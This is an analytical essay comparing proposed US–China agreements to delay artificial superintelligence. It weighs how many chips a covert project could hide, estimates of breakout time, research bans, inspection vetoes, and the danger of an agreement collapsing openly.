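Governments have accepted limits below what they already possessed. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But a scrapped battleship, unlike a deleted AI model, cannot survive as a copy, and the signatories knew from the start which ships they would lose. A government joining an AI agreement with adjustable limits would accept future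 cuts of unknown size. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could refuse to extend an emergency cut beyond thirty days, and so block a lasting reduction that hurt its own companies.

### How large a covert project could be

*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a longer and more elaborate agreement called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the proposal in July. The scenario is a recommendation in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

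The two countries first locate their chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s they raise the permitted level of AI capability together, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts while AIs that capable work on safety. Unlike the pause in Gan's model, this agreement lets capability rise for several years.

Kokotajlo's team estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments acted competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch of the story that follows a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000.

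The range for hidden chips is similar to Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The comparison is loose, because smugglers were evading American export controls, while a covert project would have to evade inspectors. China could also begin diverting chips more than a year ahead, or the United States could carry out its part poorly.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a project with 1.5% of the compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The agreement should therefore achieve its purpose before then. The JCPOA was meant to give a year of breakout time whenever Iran chose to cheat, whereas the decade in Plan A limits how long the agreement itself can safely last.

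Alexander also doubts, for political reasons, that an agreement could last much longer. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and the JCPOA lasted barely two years. *AI Breakout Time* attributes the JCPOA's failure to politics unrelated to its design, but an AI agreement would be exposed to politics too.

### Ten years for one year's work

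One reader of the scenario objected that the covert project is implausibly slow. The deal takes effect in early 2030, when an open race would produce superintelligence in about a year, but the covert project does not match top experts until around 2043 or reach superintelligence until around 2044.

The team replies that the project has far fewer chips. In the discussion below *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member says a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute leading laboratories had before the deal. Another reply compares the 500,000 hidden chips with roughly 100 million in use worldwide for AI research and development.

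The reply is consistent with the other assumptions of Kokotajlo's team. By the team's rule, which Forethought cites, ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so with a thirtieth of the compute, one year's work would take about 11 years. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, it would take about five and a half. Readers who doubt the estimate of a decade may think that research depends less on compute than the team assumes.

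The estimate also depends on how much the project can learn from others. Plan A would have companies publish their research, including methods that regulators forbid them to use, and a covert project could use all of it. If published methods tripled efficiency every year, the project would make up a thirtyfold shortage of compute in a little over three years. It would then have as much effective compute as a leading laboratory had when the deal began.

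Kokotajlo's team knows about this problem, which is one reason the plan relies mainly on more compute to improve lawful AI, since a covert project can copy ideas but not data centres. The team also expects some advances to be difficult to transfer, such as huge collections of training tasks and methods that work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments partly support the point about scale, although they tested past methods on small models.

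A different endpoint would change the answer just as much. At 40% of their rated speed, 500,000 H100s perform about 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If efficiency did not improve, they would perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP in a decade. They could train a dangerous model that needed only 10^28 FLOP in about 19 months.

Critics also worry that the project could discover a much more efficient kind of AI, perhaps one that learns as the brain does. One commenter assumes that a brain performs about as many operations per second as a single H100, in which case the project already has enough hardware for hundreds of thousands of brains. In the *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* discussion, the team answers that such leaps have rarely happened with so little compute, and that people have long tried to build brain-like AI without success. This argument is reasonable for the next few years but weaker over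 a decade, because the project's researchers might by then have the help of capable AI.

The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can fully automate coding. The team says covert projects would be much more worrying if governments waited until after that point, and less worrying if they acted earlier.

### What the scenario can establish

The team estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project would surpass top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects and say they remain very uncertain. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens.

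These percentages are judgements, because nobody has a record of past covert AI projects from which to calculate how often they succeed or how long they take. Analysts also disagreed about Iran's breakout time, but they had years of data on its centrifuges.

The estimates also depend on a favorable scenario. Alexander explains that America makes only good decisions in it, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it suits them. The researcher Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were included for realism. A badly run American inspection effort could miss many more chips than the interval allows.

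A year-by-year scenario is still useful because it shows dependencies that are easy to miss in a general proposal. Publishing research affects how long a covert project takes, and the agreement must specify where data centres are located and who can shut them down. The scenario cannot show that its chosen rates are correct, but experiments could test some of them. For example, governments could have one team try to hide a known number of chips from another, or give researchers a small cluster and measure how much they gain from published methods.

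### Restricting research as well as chips

MIRI's drafters would ban much of the research that would be published under Plan A. They argue that limits on chips alone would become harder to enforce as training came to need less compute. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to watch would shrink from the draft's limit of 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Inspectors would then have to consider monitoring ordinary consumer computers, which the drafters think would be wrong even if it were possible.

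Gradual progress would at least give some warning, but the drafters also worry about sudden advances. They cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Methods unrelated to today's AI might need few specialised chips.

The draft would therefore prohibit or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient chips, and ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Approved training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

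Inspectors would have to monitor people as well as equipment. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They suggest interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations and checks on where former AI researchers work. These measures might expose a large secret programme, but the drafters concede that a few people using ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

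A successful research ban would lengthen breakout time by making a violator do the research in secret as well as the training. But the time would be no easier to calculate, because inspectors can estimate how much work 16 chips can do in a year but have no comparable way to estimate what a small team of researchers might discover.

The drafters acknowledge that letting countries keep their chips shortens breakout time. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters instead rely on inspections and enforcement to stop a violator in time. Enforcement could include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

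That trust is questionable. The draft allows inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, but only if the governing council agrees unanimously. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each country's intelligence agencies could still investigate the other, and a veto would arouse suspicion, but an inspection would provide more certainty.

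### Allies against a common danger

In *The Coalition*, MIRI suggests that a wartime alliance is a better comparison for its proposed agreement than non-proliferation. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together despite their rivalry, and Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. On this view, the United States and China could cooperate without trusting each other if both believed that superintelligence might destroy them.

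MIRI prefers this comparison partly because it doubts that deterrence would be enough. Some companies or governments may want the rewards of superintelligence so much that no threat would stop them, so the members would have to make building it impossible. The comparison also helps explain why members might accept large costs. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its yearly output, and MIRI expects its agreement to cost far less.

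The alliance comparison addresses a government's reasons for complying, which a breakout estimate leaves out. A country that fears superintelligence as much as its rival does has little reason to race for it in secret. But in the future MIRI describes as plausible, either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other only has serious doubts about its safety. The more confident government would still want to know how quickly the other could break out if those doubts faded.

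MIRI accepts that the comparison with wartime alliances is imperfect. The danger from superintelligence is less obvious than an invading army, and it would come from the members' own laboratories. Wartime alliances also tend to end when the threat does, as when China's civil war resumed after Japan's defeat. An AI agreement might have to last for decades while its members disagreed about whether the danger had passed.

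### Four assumptions behind the disagreements

The proposals reach different conclusions largely because they start from different assumptions.

| Assumption | *AI Breakout Time* | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | AI that improves itself, or helps with biological attacks | AI better than top experts, then superintelligence | superintelligence |
| Efficiency | research bans stop most gains | gains continue slowly | gains continue quickly unless banned |
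| Leakage | occasional, and the limits tighten in response | expected, because research is public | reduced by bans on publishing and teaching |
| Starting capability | below the best models of September 2026 | about a year before AI automates coding | models that exist when the agreement begins |

Plan A and *AI Breakout Time* conflict most sharply over the endpoint. Plan A involves deliberately building AIs as capable as the best human experts and relying on guarded data centres to keep them safe. Such AIs would probably be past the danger level in *AI Breakout Time*, a level that includes the ability to help with biological attacks. The decade in Plan A and the two to three years in the essay are therefore times to different events, and neither estimate refutes the other.

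How much a violation matters also depends on the AI and chips that other countries have. A member of the Plan A team argues that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage while everyone else had expert-level AI. If the world had instead dismantled its chip industry, the same project might improve its methods ten- or a hundredfold over a decade and end up far ahead. A strict halt gives a violator more work to do, but it also leaves other countries with weaker AI and fewer chips to respond with.

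### Covert violation and open collapse

Kokotajlo's team thinks Plan A is much more likely to fail openly than through secret cheating. It puts the chance that the deal will dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040 at about 50%, compared with 10% for an undetected covert project. The decade-long estimate applies only to the covert project. If a government openly abandoned the agreement, others would know at once, but that government could use all the chips the agreement had allowed it to keep.

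Tom Davidson of Forethought calls these chips "dry tinder". Plan A holds back software improvements while the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, the postponed intelligence explosion would happen much faster. Davidson's figures use the same rule under which the covert project was slow. The table also applies the square-root rule from Gan's model, and its figures are for an explosion that would have taken a year without the extra compute.

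| Situation | Tenfold compute gives 5× speed | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| Covert project with a thirtieth of a laboratory's compute | 11 years | 5.5 years |
| Open collapse in 2033 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Open collapse in 2040 | 14 hours | 4 days |

Kokotajlo's team can't easily avoid both problems by changing the rule. If compute matters a great deal, a covert project is slow but a collapse is extremely dangerous. A rule that gives compute less weight makes the collapse slower but also lets the covert project finish sooner.

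The shortest estimates are probably too short. A commenter on Forethought's article points out that some research steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to run, more chips won't finish it in an hour. Davidson's concern would still apply if such delays stretched the explosion to a few months, since governments might need that long to agree on a response. And if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a rapid explosion, Plan A's extra chips could make one possible.

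The plan relies on each country threatening to destroy the other's compute. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted permission from the rival country.

Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed American data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return. Each country would also have a reserve of stored chips that the other could not reach. In 2040 the United States would have just under twice as much working compute as China, but ten times as much in reserve, so mutual destruction would leave China further behind. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would do enormous damage to their economies.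 Davidson considers letting AI systems order the strikes automatically to make the threat credible, but then a false alarm could be disastrous.

Capping compute instead, as Davidson prefers, would make a collapse less dangerous but would help covert projects, because lawful progress would then come mainly from software. Governments therefore have to decide whether they fear a collapse or a covert project more. Based on the team's own probabilities, collapse seems to deserve more weight than it gets in a breakout estimate for a covert project.

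Some proposals try to slow withdrawal from an agreement. MIRI's draft would require a year's notice, during which the departing country would give up or disable its larger groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could obtain enough chips to catch up, and that members would then need to leave quickly to stay ahead.

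A long notice period protects the remaining members from one that leaves, but a short one is what protects all of them from outsiders. Neither helps if a government stops complying on the day it gives notice. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build weapons despite sanctions. On Davidson's figures for 2033, a country that kept its chips could complete an intelligence explosion two weeks after giving notice, before either notice period ended.
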